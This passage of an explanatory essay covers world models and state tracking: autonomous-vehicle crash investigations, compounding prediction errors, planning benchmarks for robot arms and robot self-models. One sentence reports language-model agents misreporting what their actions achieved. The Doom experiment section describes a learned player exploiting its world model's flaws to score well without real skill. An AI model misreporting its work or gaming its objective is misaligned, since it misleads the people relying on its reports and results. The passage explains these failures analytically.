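| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the woman's earlier positions to predict her path. It had up to four seconds of sightings that together showed someone crossing the road, but it repeatedly treated her as a newly detected object.

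When a classification lasted long enough for a new history to build up, a second assumption led to wrong predictions. The software assigned each type of object a typical goal, and for vehicles and bicycles in a lane, the goal was to travel along it. It therefore predicted that she would continue up the next lane while she was walking across it. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. If it had consistently classified her as one, it might have predicted her path from her observed velocity.

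At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car still had enough room to stop. The recorded speeds imply that it was about 48 metres from the point of impact. Uber's designers had limited its automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s², building up by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, stopping from 44.6 mph takes about 42 metres, ignoring any delay in the brakes. By the time the software recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained.

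The system then suppressed braking for one second, during which the car travelled about 19 metres. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently. The designers relied on the human operator to step in, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. After the delay, the system sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown, because it was not designed to brake hard when it could no longer prevent a collision. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

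Besides the tracking problems, the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid or soften the collision, and it criticised Uber's inadequate safety culture. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests. Volvo simulated that system with ideal sensors and 20 variations of the woman's movement. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them, often by slowing enough to let her walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

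After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when the object was reclassified. Uber told investigators that the new software would have identified the woman correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). This is Uber's own estimate, for software it revised with knowledge of this crash.

### San Francisco, 2023

The second error happened on 2 October 2023, when a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. A more stable classification would not have prevented this error.

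The best technical account of the crash is in the investigation that Cruise (2024) commissioned and published. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company told regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash. The published technical part is redacted, as Koopman (2024) notes in his own analysis. Exponent also relied on data from Cruise and could not guarantee that the data were accurate.

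The Cruise car correctly tracked the woman as a pedestrian until the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Its software had compared the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan with its own, but had not checked whether those two might collide, so its forecast failed even though its estimate of the scene at that point was correct. As she tumbled over the Nissan, the Cruise car tracked her only intermittently. She landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. It began to brake and steer 0.25 seconds before impact because it detected something in the space ahead, and it struck her at 18.6 mph.

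To respond to a collision, the software had to work out where on the car it had occurred, and it used the object's last tracked position to do so. But the woman was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidars could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software wrongly placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

The car was meant to make an emergency stop and stay where it was after a frontal impact, but to pull over in the outermost lane after a side impact. It stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her, already in that lane. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software rejected the position and the car set off again within a tenth of a second. It reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

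Her feet and lower legs were visible to the left-hand camera throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but didn't classify or track them. It also failed to infer that she might well be under the car, even though she had been in front of it before the collision and had not appeared anywhere else since. The car finally stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact, because the software treated a mismatch in the speed of its left rear wheel as a fault in the car.

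Exponent concluded that the software's intermittent classification of the woman had not contributed to the dragging, because after a collision the software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle like a pedestrian. The cause was the software's wrong estimate of her position, and the map error contributed. In Tempe, the software had the woman's approximate position but had lost the record of her path.

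Exponent judged that a human driver would probably also have hit the woman, but that an attentive one would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023, according to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Cruise described the same defect as Exponent, which was that after a collision the car might pull over when it should stay still, for instance if a pedestrian was low on the ground in its path.

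### Waymo's robotaxis in 2025 and 2026

Uber's and Cruise's software are past systems, so they are weak evidence of how often today's driverless cars make such errors. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and in which someone was injured or an airbag went off. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo itself estimates that its cars have 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do in the same cities.

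Recent investigations still show how hard it is to know what is around a vehicle. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a pupil near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* gave an early account in which the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the NTSB's later preliminary findings, based on video, that she got out of the last of five queued cars and crossed quickly between it and the car in front. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph and braked but still hit her, and she reported minor injuries.

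This is close to the example of the van, except that a car outside a school should start with a stronger belief that a pedestrian is hidden. If that initial probability is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the same failure to detect anyone leaves a probability of 0.08, almost four times as high. The preliminary findings do not establish whether the Waymo should have been going more slowly.

In another case, a person supplied the wrong information. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. According to Land Line, the car sent a remote assistant the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus too.

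Cars can treat such an answer as one more observation. Suppose a car's sensors indicate a 0.9 probability that the signals are active. Assistants answer "no" 5% of the time when the signals are active and 95% of the time when they are not. After a "no", the probability that the signals are active is still 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 0.32. That would be high enough to justify waiting or asking a second person.

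Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses. On 6 November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the fix had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Most of the reported incidents occurred after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the new software was fully deployed. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) also reports that illegal passes continued. The fix did not eliminate them, but it may have made them less frequent, since the later incidents came from almost a year of driving.

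Surroundings can also change after engineers have mapped them. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports a June 2026 recall after several Waymos drove past ramp closures into construction sites. An outdated map can show a closed ramp as open, so the car has to rely on its sensors when they conflict with the map. The Cruise car would have needed a similar way to detect its mislabelled lane edge.

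### Files, web pages and long conversations

A software agent also has to keep track of surroundings that change. An agent that books travel might read a fare early in a task and pay 30 steps later. An agent that tidies a shared folder might list the files, then delete some that a colleague has edited since. Such agents usually see only the page or file they open, so their knowledge of everything else can become outdated.

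Suppose a colleague has a 2% chance of editing a particular file during each step the agent takes. After 30 steps, the chance that the file is unchanged is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. The agent's record of the file stays the same during that time, so the agent needs to account for the record's age.

Many language-model agents have no separate state estimator and work from a transcript of what they have done and read, which corresponds to the history h(t). The transcript keeps old facts beside new ones. If a traveller asks for a flight on Tuesday and later changes it to Wednesday, both requests remain, and the model has to work out which one applies. Kaelbling and colleagues showed that an agent with a correct belief state doesn't need the full history, but an agent that has only the history must still infer the belief state from it.

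The agent also has to work out which object each reference refers to, as a car has to work out which object each sighting belongs to. "The report" may mean one file at the start of a conversation and another by the end, and two folders may contain files with the same name. If the transcript grows too long, the agent's software may replace the earlier part with a summary. Like a pedestrian missing from the car's latent state, anything the summary leaves out is unavailable to the agent unless it can look it up again.

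Othello-GPT is some evidence that a language model can learn to track a changing state from a sequence of moves. But every change to an Othello board appears in that sequence, while a colleague's edit to a shared file doesn't appear in an agent's transcript. The survey of language-model agents discussed earlier described agents that misreported what their actions had accomplished. This could happen if an agent treated sending a command as proof of its result, for example by recording a file as deleted without checking that it was gone.

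Zhu points out that even when an agent sees the complete state, past results can help it identify how its environment works. If two delete commands have failed in a folder, the agent may not have permission to delete anything there. His framework assumes that the environment's rules stay fixed during an episode. If an administrator changes the permissions halfway through, the earlier failures become misleading.

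Software agents have one advantage over cars because many of their observations are quick and almost exact. An agent can reopen a file to check it just before deleting it, whereas a car can't see what is behind a van. Somebody could still edit the file between the check and the deletion. Engineers can guard against this by making the command conditional, so that the storage system deletes the file only if its contents still match the version the agent read.

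## Predicting what an action will do

Once the delivery robot knows where the cleaner and the ladder are, it has to predict where they will be after it pushes the door or turns back for the other entrance. It does this with a rollout, in which only the first step starts from something the robot has observed, and every later step starts from the previous prediction, including any errors in it.

### How small errors grow

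Suppose one step can misplace an object by at most ε. The next step adds a new error of up to ε and also carries the old one forward. The old error may shrink or grow on the way, depending on how the object moves. Let L, the Lipschitz constant, be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the difference between two starting points. If e(t) is the error after t steps, then:

e(t+1) ≤ L × e(t) + ε

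If the rollout starts from the correct state, the limit on the error is ε after one step, ε + Lε after two, and ε + Lε + L²ε after three. Adding up the terms for T steps gives:

e(T) ≤ ε(L^T − 1) / (L − 1) if L ≠ 1

e(T) ≤ εT if L = 1

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proved an early bound of this kind for models that predict probabilities, and *SJEPA* (2026) states it for learned latent states. With ε = 1 cm, the limits are:

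| L | Example | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | A door that a spring pulls shut | 6.5 cm | 9.9 cm | 10 cm |
| 1 | A robot rolling straight across a flat floor | 10 cm | 50 cm | 1 m |
| 1.1 | A stepladder starting to tip | 16 cm | 11.6 m | 1.4 km |

The spring pulls the door to the same place wherever it started, so old errors fade and the total error levels off. With a tipping ladder, errors grow, because a slight difference in its lean soon becomes a large one. A bound of 11.6 metres no longer constrains the prediction, because no ladder in an office can be that far from its predicted position.

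These are worst cases, in which every error is as large as possible and points the same way. If the errors at L = 1 are random and independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error after 50 steps is about 7 cm instead of 50 cm. But the table also assumes a perfect starting state. An initial error of e(0) can add as much as L^T × e(0), so misplacing the ladder by 1 cm at the start can add another 1.17 metres after 50 steps at L = 1.1. Improving the model enough to halve ε lets the robot look only about seven steps further ahead for the same error at L = 1.1.

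A single value of L is a simplification, because errors grow at different rates during the same motion. While the door swings freely, a centimetre's error stays roughly a centimetre. When the door reaches the ladder, that centimetre may determine whether it brushes past a leg or knocks the leg away. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) says that L > 1 is the norm in tasks with a lot of contact between objects. The predictions that matter most to the cleaner, those about contact, are therefore among the hardest to make.

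Learned models can also lose information during a rollout. In *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026), simulated agents moved through newly generated worlds for 512 steps. When an agent returned to a room, its world model had to predict what the room looked like from stored images. When the model's own earlier predictions replaced some of these images, two of the designs tested lost almost all their ability to retrieve the room. In both designs, part of the network used a form of attention that covers only a limited stretch of recent frames.

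Planning with a world model gets harder as the goal gets farther away. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) tested three world models in a simulated maze. Planning with short learned sequences of movements, called skills, reached 71–90% of goals one cell away but only 3–11% of goals four cells away. Planning with individual movements reached at most 1% of goals two cells away. Growing prediction errors explain only part of the decline with distance, since a longer route also gives the planner many more sequences to search.

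### Plans that succeed only in the model

Searching through more options makes the model's errors more harmful. Suppose the robot compares 1,000 routes that would all take 60 seconds, and its estimate of each is off by a random amount, typically 5 seconds. The best route will appear to take about 44 seconds, and the robot will choose it because of the error. With only ten routes, the best would appear to take about 52 seconds. A planner that searches for actions that score well in the model tends to find ones the model overrates, which researchers call model exploitation.

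The classic case is *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which used a version of the video game Doom where the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score was the number of time steps the player survived, up to 2,100, or about a minute. A neural network learned to imitate the game from 10,000 rounds of random play. It compressed each image to 64 numbers and predicted the 64 numbers for the next image, along with whether the player would die. A second, very small network then learned to play entirely inside this imitation.

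In early experiments, the player found a way of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from shooting at all during some rounds. It could also make a fireball disappear as it formed by moving in a certain way. Neither trick existed in the real game. The player could find them partly because it had access to the model's internal numbers as well as its predicted images.

Ha and Schmidhuber responded by making the imitation more random. A setting called temperature controlled how much chance entered each prediction:

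| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moved at random scored 210 in the real game, so the players with nearly perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the player didn't need a trick, because the model almost always chose the most likely continuation, in which no fireball formed, and so the monsters never fired whatever the player did. More randomness brought the fireballs back and made the tricks unreliable, but too much made the game too hard to learn. Ha and Schmidhuber found the best setting only by testing the players in the real game, which a designer can't do with a robot whose mistakes would injure someone.

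The same thing could happen with the cleaner. If the robot compares 800 ways of pushing the door, and its model wrongly predicts that the ladder vanishes in one of them, that push will look both fast and harmless, so a robot following a careful ethical rule would choose it. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the Doom study, explains that such plans usually fail because they lead to situations unlike those in the training data, and the model is unreliable in such unfamiliar situations.

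### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to stop the rollout early. At L = 1.1, the limit on the error after 10 steps is 16 cm rather than 11.6 metres. But a short rollout leaves out later harm. A three-second simulation of the detour would show the robot driving safely down an empty corridor, but not the patient who dies before it arrives. Designers often add a learned estimate of what happens after the rollout ends, but this estimate can also be wrong.

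The robot can also replan. It carries out only the first action of its plan, observes the result and plans again from there, so errors don't accumulate from one plan to the next. The robot arm in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a paper from Meta, works this way. Replanning requires a new search at every step, and unless the robot partly commits to its earlier choices, it can waver, which is what stopped Winfield's robot from saving anyone. Replanning also can't undo harm the first action has already done, such as knocking the cleaner down.

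Another approach is to train an ensemble of several models on the same data from different random starting points. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats disagreement among the models as a warning that they may be extrapolating beyond their data. Suppose five models predict that a quick push will move the ladder by 0, 0, 1, 2 and 40 cm. The average is 8.6 cm and the standard deviation is 15.7. For a slow push, they predict 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2 cm, with an average of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A cautious robot can add the standard deviation to the average for each push and compare the totals, which are 24.3 for the quick push and 2.1 for the slow one. However, five models take about five times as much computation as one, and they can all be wrong in the same way. For example, if nobody was on a ladder in the training data, the models may all wrongly predict that moving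 an occupied ladder is harmless.

Penalising disagreement makes the robot avoid actions it knows little about. This is reasonable when the robot has a familiar alternative, but in a dilemma it may not have one. If both the push and the detour are unfamiliar, the penalty lowers both scores, and the robot may end up choosing whichever occurred more often in training. If it has spent thousands of hours standing still, the penalty will bias it towards standing still, even as the patient gets worse.

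Some designers avoid feeding each prediction into the next. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) trains a separate prediction for each number of steps ahead, so the prediction for step 50 doesn't depend on the one for step 49. For a 50-step plan, this makes one of the two terms in the paper's upper bound on planning error 25 times smaller and leaves the other unchanged. Gao and Xu's *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) uses one network that takes in the first few actions of a plan together and predicts their combined effect. They report a higher average success rate and much less planning time than with the original LeWorldModel. However, according to *Beyond Myopic World Models*, the combined effect of many actions can be harder to learn than the effect of one.

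The remaining option is to keep the chain but train the model on its own predictions, so that it learns to recover from its mistakes. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) first trained robot models on chains of two predictions. When they used these models to move a simulated arm around a kitchen appliance, larger models often did no better than smaller ones. They then lengthened the chains to ten predictions for the final phase of training. Prediction errors fell, and performance rose steadily with the amount of training computation. That phase also added higher-resolution images, so the longer chains may not account for the whole improvement. Each training step also required more computation.

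### Watching and intervening

All these remedies assume that the model has learned what actions cause, but a model that has learned only from recordings may instead have learned what tends to accompany those actions.

Suppose the delivery robot learns from recordings of human operators who steered earlier robots by remote control. The operators could see through a window in the door, but the recordings don't include that view. Someone is behind the door on 200 of 1,000 visits, and pushing the door then injures them 10% of the time. The operators nearly always noticed them and went round.

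| | Nobody behind the door | Someone behind the door |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 800 | 200 |
| Pushes by the operators | 800 | 2 |
| Expected injuries from those pushes | 0 | 0.2 |
| Expected injuries if the robot pushes on every visit | 0 | 20 |

In the recordings, 0.2 injuries in 802 pushes is a rate of about 0.025%. If the robot pushes whenever it arrives, the rate will be 2%, which is 80 times as high. Write u for whether someone is behind the door. The two rates are:

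p(injury | push) = Σ p(injury | push, u) × p(u | push)

p(injury | do(push)) = Σ p(injury | push, u) × p(u)

The sums run over both values of u. The word "do", from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, marks an action that somebody imposes from outside rather than one observed in the data. The first formula weights each case by how often it occurred when an operator chose to push, and the second by how often it occurs overall. A million more recordings would make the estimate of 0.025% more precise but would not move it closer to 2%. To estimate the 2%, the designers would have to record what the operators saw, or have robots push at random times with dummies behind the door.

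Video without recorded actions is even less useful for this, so Meta's researchers prepared *V-JEPA 2* for planning by adding about 62 hours of robot arm video with the arm's movements recorded. Recording the actions is necessary, but it doesn't fully remove the problem in the example, because people steered the arm and may have responded to things the camera missed.

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that agents need causal knowledge to keep performing well across a large enough set of shifts in conditions, such as cleaners changing their hours or a camera becoming cloudy. The agent may change its policy for each shift. If its expected utility stays close to the best possible across these shifts, an investigator who knows its policies can work out an approximate causal model of the variables that affect its utility. The closer the agent is to optimal,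 the more accurate this model is. An agent that had learned only the 0.025% figure would fail once the operators stopped looking through the window.

The theorem covers only decisions that don't change the other variables on which the agent's utility depends. A doctor's diagnosis, for example, doesn't alter the disease. A robot's push does change such variables, so the theorem doesn't show that a robust robot must know the effects of its own pushes. It also doesn't show that any particular training method produces a robust agent.

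### Robot arms that plan towards a picture

Meta's researchers tested V-JEPA 2-AC, the version of their model that takes actions as input, on Franka robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in its training data. Each arm received a picture of the desired result and a view from one ordinary camera. To choose a movement, the planner sampled 800 candidates, predicted the latent state after each, and kept those closest to the latent state of the picture. It then sampled around those and repeated this ten times. The researchers compared it with Cosmos, NVIDIA's video-generating model, which they had adapted to the same arm.

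| Task, second laboratory | V-JEPA 2-AC | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 50% | 0% |
| Planning time per action | 16 seconds | 4 minutes |

V-JEPA 2-AC planned faster than Cosmos because it didn't have to generate images, even though it considered ten times as many possibilities in each round. Planning the 18 actions of a full pick-and-place task took it almost five minutes, compared with over an hour for Cosmos. There were only ten trials per task, so a result of 50% is compatible with a true success rate between about 19% and 81%. The researchers also helped the arm by supplying pictures of two intermediate stages for pick-and-place, and by trying several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked well.

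Zholus and colleagues, also at Meta, built its successor. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of robot actions from 12 kinds of robot. On a real Franka arm, given only a picture of the final result, the largest model grasped objects in 67% of trials, lifted them in 50%, and picked and placed them in 27%. V-JEPA 2-AC had a higher pick-and-place rate, but it was also given intermediate pictures. Planning several steps ahead took the newer model "several seconds" on multiple GPUs.

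The order in which the models learned abilities matters more for moral dilemmas than their success rates. In a simulated kitchen, models learned to move the arm accurately after about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training. Moving while holding an object took about 3 × 10²⁰, and getting around an obstacle took between 10²¹ and 10²². No model could push an object towards a target until about 10²². To protect the cleaner, the delivery robot needs to know what a push does to something else, and the models learned this last. Zholus and colleagues also estimate that their models are close to the best accuracy the current data allows, and that further progress will probably need more varied recordings.

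A model's structure can matter as well as its size. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) represents a scene as a set of objects instead of a grid of image patches. It succeeded in 86.1% of trials on four families of simulated arm tasks, compared with 35.2% for a V-JEPA 2.1 baseline. Replacing only the baseline's predictor raised its success rate to 58.3%, so representing objects doesn't account for the whole difference.

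Smaller models plan much faster. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026) compared two models on a simulated cube task, allowing each 45,000 predictions per plan. The smaller one, LeWorldModel, took about 1.2 seconds per plan, and DINO-WM took about 91. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trains a network to propose plans instead of sampling them, which cut the number of rollouts by a factor of 1,000. Planning became only 13 times faster, because a GPU can already run many rollouts in parallel. *Fast-JEPA* (2026) reports an average success rate of 96.5% at about 11 milliseconds per plan, more than fast enough for Winfield's half-second cycle. These are simple simulated tasks, such as pushing a block on a flat surface, and the speed doesn't carry over to a corridor full of people who react to the robot.

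### Games, generated worlds and text

Danijar Hafner and colleagues' Dreamer 4 (2025) is a more successful descendant of the Doom experiment. Its world model learned Minecraft from recordings of people playing, and the agent then practised only inside the model. Finding diamonds in the real game takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and the agent succeeded in 0.7% of its attempts. That rate is low, but no earlier agent had found any diamonds without practising in the game itself. The model learned most of what it knew from video without recorded actions and needed recorded actions for only a small share of the footage, which suggests that designers can add knowledge of actions with fairly little extra data. However, a Minecraft player who dies can start again, so mistakes have limited consequences.

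Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) generates a world from a written description and lets a person or an agent move through it at 24 frames per second. The world stays consistent for a few minutes. DeepMind acknowledged that the range of possible actions was limited and that the model had trouble simulating several independent agents in one place. The delivery robot would need a model that can handle both a wider range of actions and several agents to predict what will happen between itself, the cleaner and the patient.

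World-action models use one network to both predict and act. *From Generation to Simulation* gives Cosmos Policy as an example, and Zholus and colleagues describe another, Dyna-2. Its developers trained it on a million hours of video of people and robots and measured how well it predicted actions. Predicting actions well makes a robot capable, but it doesn't show whether the network would correctly predict the result of an action it should reject. τ₀-VLA is closer to Winfield's consequence engine because it uses a separate world model to score possible subtasks before the robot chooses one.

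A language model can also act as a simulator by reading a description of a situation and an action, then writing what happens next. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024) tested GPT-4 on text games in which the correct result of each action was known. When an action changed something in a nontrivial way, GPT-4 got the new state right at most 59.9% of the time. If errors are independent, a simulator with that accuracy has about a 0.6% chance of getting ten such changes in a row right. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, but their errors also compound over many steps. Under the same assumption, a simulator that is right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting 100 steps right.

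### Whether video models follow physical laws

Bingyi Kang and colleagues tested whether a video model can discover physical laws by watching in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024). They trained models on simulated videos of simple shapes that moved and collided, so they could calculate exactly what should happen next. The models were accurate in situations similar to their training data but failed outside that range, and making them larger did not solve the problem. When the training videos included only slow and fast balls, a medium-speed ball tended to speed up or slow down towards a speed the model had seen. Models that had seen only red balls and blue squares could turn a blue ball into a blue square. The researchers concluded that the models were imitating the most similar training examples, with more weight on colour than on shape or speed.

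*IntPhys 2* (2025) uses realistic scenes instead. It shows pairs of videos, one of which contains an impossible event, such as an object disappearing behind a screen or passing through something solid. Most of the models tested did no better than chance at telling possible events from impossible ones, while people were almost always right. Both studies predate this year's models, so they are weak evidence about how often current systems make such mistakes.

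*From Generation to Simulation*, a survey of 200 works up to June 2026, still found the same kinds of failure: objects that appear or vanish without cause, collisions that look wrong, and identical actions that have different results at different times. The survey attributes these failures to models learning which visual patterns tend to follow one another, not the laws that produce them. It also found that only 6 of 163 systems let a user query the state of an object or a physical quantity while the simulation runs. With the other systems, a robot would have to work out whether the cleaner had fallen from the generated images or latent numbers.

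### Rare events

Dilemmas are rare, and so are many of the harms involved. Suppose a push leaves the ladder in place 99 times in 100 and knocks it 100 cm away the other time, and nothing in the camera image indicates which will happen. A model trained to predict a single number with the smallest average absolute error should predict 0 cm, because its average error is then 1 cm, lower than for any other prediction. A model trained on squared error should predict 1 cm, a distance the ladder never moves. V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA both predict a single future and learn by reducing absolute errors, although in many latent numbers rather than one. Even with perfect training, such a model could leave out the fall for the same reason that the Doom monsters stopped shooting at low temperature.

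A model that predicts a probability distribution, as *VJEPA* (2026) proposes, can represent a rare outcome such as a fall. A robot using the model may still miss that outcome if it samples too few futures. It must simulate the same action about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 outcome. By the same calculation, if 3,000 pushes recorded in the training data injured nobody, the true injury rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000.

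The robot tests above measured whether an arm reached or moved an object, not whether it foresaw an injury, but they do show that performance falls in unfamiliar conditions. *Fast-JEPA* dropped from 96.5% to 73.8% when test conditions differed from those in training. Even an ordinary task can be rare in a particular dataset. In experiments by Zholus and colleagues, π₀.₅, a model that takes written instructions, picked and placed objects in 53% of trials but never completed the task of lifting one. The researchers suspect its training data contained too few instructions with words like "lift".

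Text may cover rare harms better than robot recordings do, because people write about falls from ladders far more often than robots' cameras record them. A robot could therefore use a language model to predict that the cleaner might fall, even if the model can't predict how far the ladder will move. Engineers can also start many rollouts from dangerous situations, such as a door already touching a ladder, and weight the results by how likely those situations are. This takes far fewer rollouts than waiting for the danger to arise by chance. However, someone has to think of the situation and estimate its probability, and the dynamics model has to be accurate in that situation.

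## Modelling the agent's own body and abilities

An agent has to know what it can do before it can list its options. If the delivery robot's arm is too slow to catch a falling ladder, a rollout in which it catches one is useless. A failed attempt may also do harm that standing still would not.

A robot with a perfect model of a ladder can still make the wrong choice about steadying it if the robot misjudges its own ability. Suppose the cleaner's stepladder starts to wobble, and the robot could reach out to steady it. If the robot does nothing, the cleaner has a 30% chance of injury. If it grips the ladder in time, nobody gets hurt, but if it misses, its arm hits the ladder and the chance of injury rises to 80%. If p is the robot's chance of success, trying carries a risk of 0.8 × (1 − p), which is below 0.3 only if p is above 0.625. A robot that estimates p at 0.9 will try, but if p is really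 0.5, trying raises the risk to 40%. A robot that estimates p at 0.5 when it is really 0.9 will do nothing, leaving the risk at 30% when it could have cut it to 8%.

### A robot that worked out its own shape

Engineers usually write a robot's body model by hand, and it becomes wrong when a part wears out or breaks. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson demonstrated a four-legged robot that inferred its shape from its own movements. It had eight motorised joints and two sensors that measured how far its body tilted. Its software assumed eight limbs but not how they were connected. The robot learned to walk as follows:

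1. It made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted.
2. The software searched for body plans that would have produced that tilt and kept 15 candidates, each of them a simulated robot.
3. It then searched for the movement on which the candidates' predictions disagreed most.
4. The robot made that movement, and the software revised the candidates to fit all the data so far.
5. After 16 rounds, the software took the most accurate candidate and used it to find a way of walking forward in simulation.
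6. The real robot walked that way.

The third step chooses movements that help distinguish the candidates. Suppose one candidate has a leg attached at the front and another has it at the side. If both predict a tilt of 10 degrees when a certain joint bends, bending that joint can't distinguish them. If they predict tilts of 5 and 25 degrees for another joint, a single measurement can rule one of them out.

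Bongard and colleagues compared the robot that chose its movements with two versions that moved at random. All three used the same number of movements and about the same computation (some 250,000 simulations). One random version made all its movements before it built any models, and the other alternated between moving and modelling. Over 30 runs of each, the robot that chose its movements found the correct arrangement of limbs more often. Alternating gave no advantage when the movements were random.

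Then the lower part of one leg came off. The robot started again from its best model, keeping the arrangement of limbs fixed and adjusting only their sizes. It inferred that the leg had become shorter and found a new gait that still moved it forward. The real robot did not travel exactly as far as its simulation predicted, which the researchers attributed mostly to friction and to postures from which it could tip either way.

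The robot could not check its model against its true shape, but it could measure how much its candidate models disagreed. Runs with less disagreement tended to end with better models, though the rank correlation was only 0.43. The designers had also given the robot a lot to start with, including a physics simulator and the number of its limbs. They tested only one kind of damage.

Recovery by trial and error would have taken hundreds or thousands of physical attempts. Bongard told Scientific American that this would be too risky for a planetary rover: "It may damage itself further or fall off a cliff." Sixteen movements are far fewer, but the robot picks them because their results are uncertain, so they are unsafe to make next to a ladder. A delivery robot should test its arm in an empty corridor before anybody depends on it.

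### Learning a body from camera images

Tilt sensors reveal little about where each part of a body is. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, used five depth cameras, which record distance as well as colour, to watch a robot arm make random movements. They trained a network on pairs of joint angles and the arm's measured shape. The network learned a signed distance function:

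f(x, A) = the distance from the point x to the surface of the arm when its joints are at the angles A

The value is zero on the surface and, by the usual convention, positive outside the arm and negative inside it. Once trained, the model needs only the joint angles. A planner can take points on an obstacle and check whether the arm would touch any of them on the way to its target. If the delivery robot had such a model, it could check whether a reach would hit the legs of the ladder without moving its arm.

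The model took up 1.1 megabytes and was accurate to about 1% of the workspace, or roughly a centimetre for an arm working in a space a metre across. The arm used it to touch a 4-centimetre ball while avoiding a large block. After damage, the robot could identify the kind of change and update the model with limited new data. Earlier methods could often detect damage but not identify it, which matters for repairs.

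The method in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023) needs less equipment. Lipson's group trained a model on two-dimensional video of an arm moving at random. They compared this to a person learning about their body in a mirror. They tested the model on two arms with four joints each, in simulation and in reality. After further training on images of just the gripper, the model could also predict where the gripper would be.

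Soft robots are harder to model because an inflatable hand has no fixed joints whose angles a sensor could read. *Controlling diverse robots by inferring Jacobian fields with deep networks* (2024) covers an inflatable hand and a soft platform as well as a rigid hand and arm. From camera images, its network infers how each visible point on the body would respond to a small change in the motor commands:

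Δx ≈ J(x) × Δu

Here Δu is the change in the commands, Δx is the resulting movement of the point x, and J(x), the Jacobian, is a table of how far each command moves that point. Suppose one unit of the first command moves a fingertip 3 mm to the right, and one unit of the second moves it 1 mm to the right and 2 mm up. To move the fingertip 4 mm right and 2 mm up, the controller adds one unit of each. The approximation holds only for small changes, so the controller has to keep observing the hand and recalculating as the hand moves.

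Chen and Tan (2026) point out in *Analytic Robot Self-Model* that a body model can match images well and still be wrong about how the body moves. They used images to model a robot arm's appearance and work out which parts move together, but located the joint axes from separate measurements of the arm's tip. On a real six-joint arm, their model's median error in predicting the tip's position was 6.4 mm, while the standard model's was 11.7 mm even after calibration. Small errors near the base matter most. A one-degree error at the shoulder of a one-metre arm misplaces the hand by 1.7 cm.

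All these camera-based models describe where a body is or how it will move. None of the measurements above concerns force, so the models would help the delivery robot avoid the ladder but not judge how gently it can push.

### Abilities without a body

A language-model agent has no physical body to model, but it has abilities, tools and permissions. Its designers can list the tools and permissions in its instructions. For example, they might write that the agent can search for flights but can't spend more than $500. This list is a small self-model written by hand, and it stays correct as long as somebody updates it.

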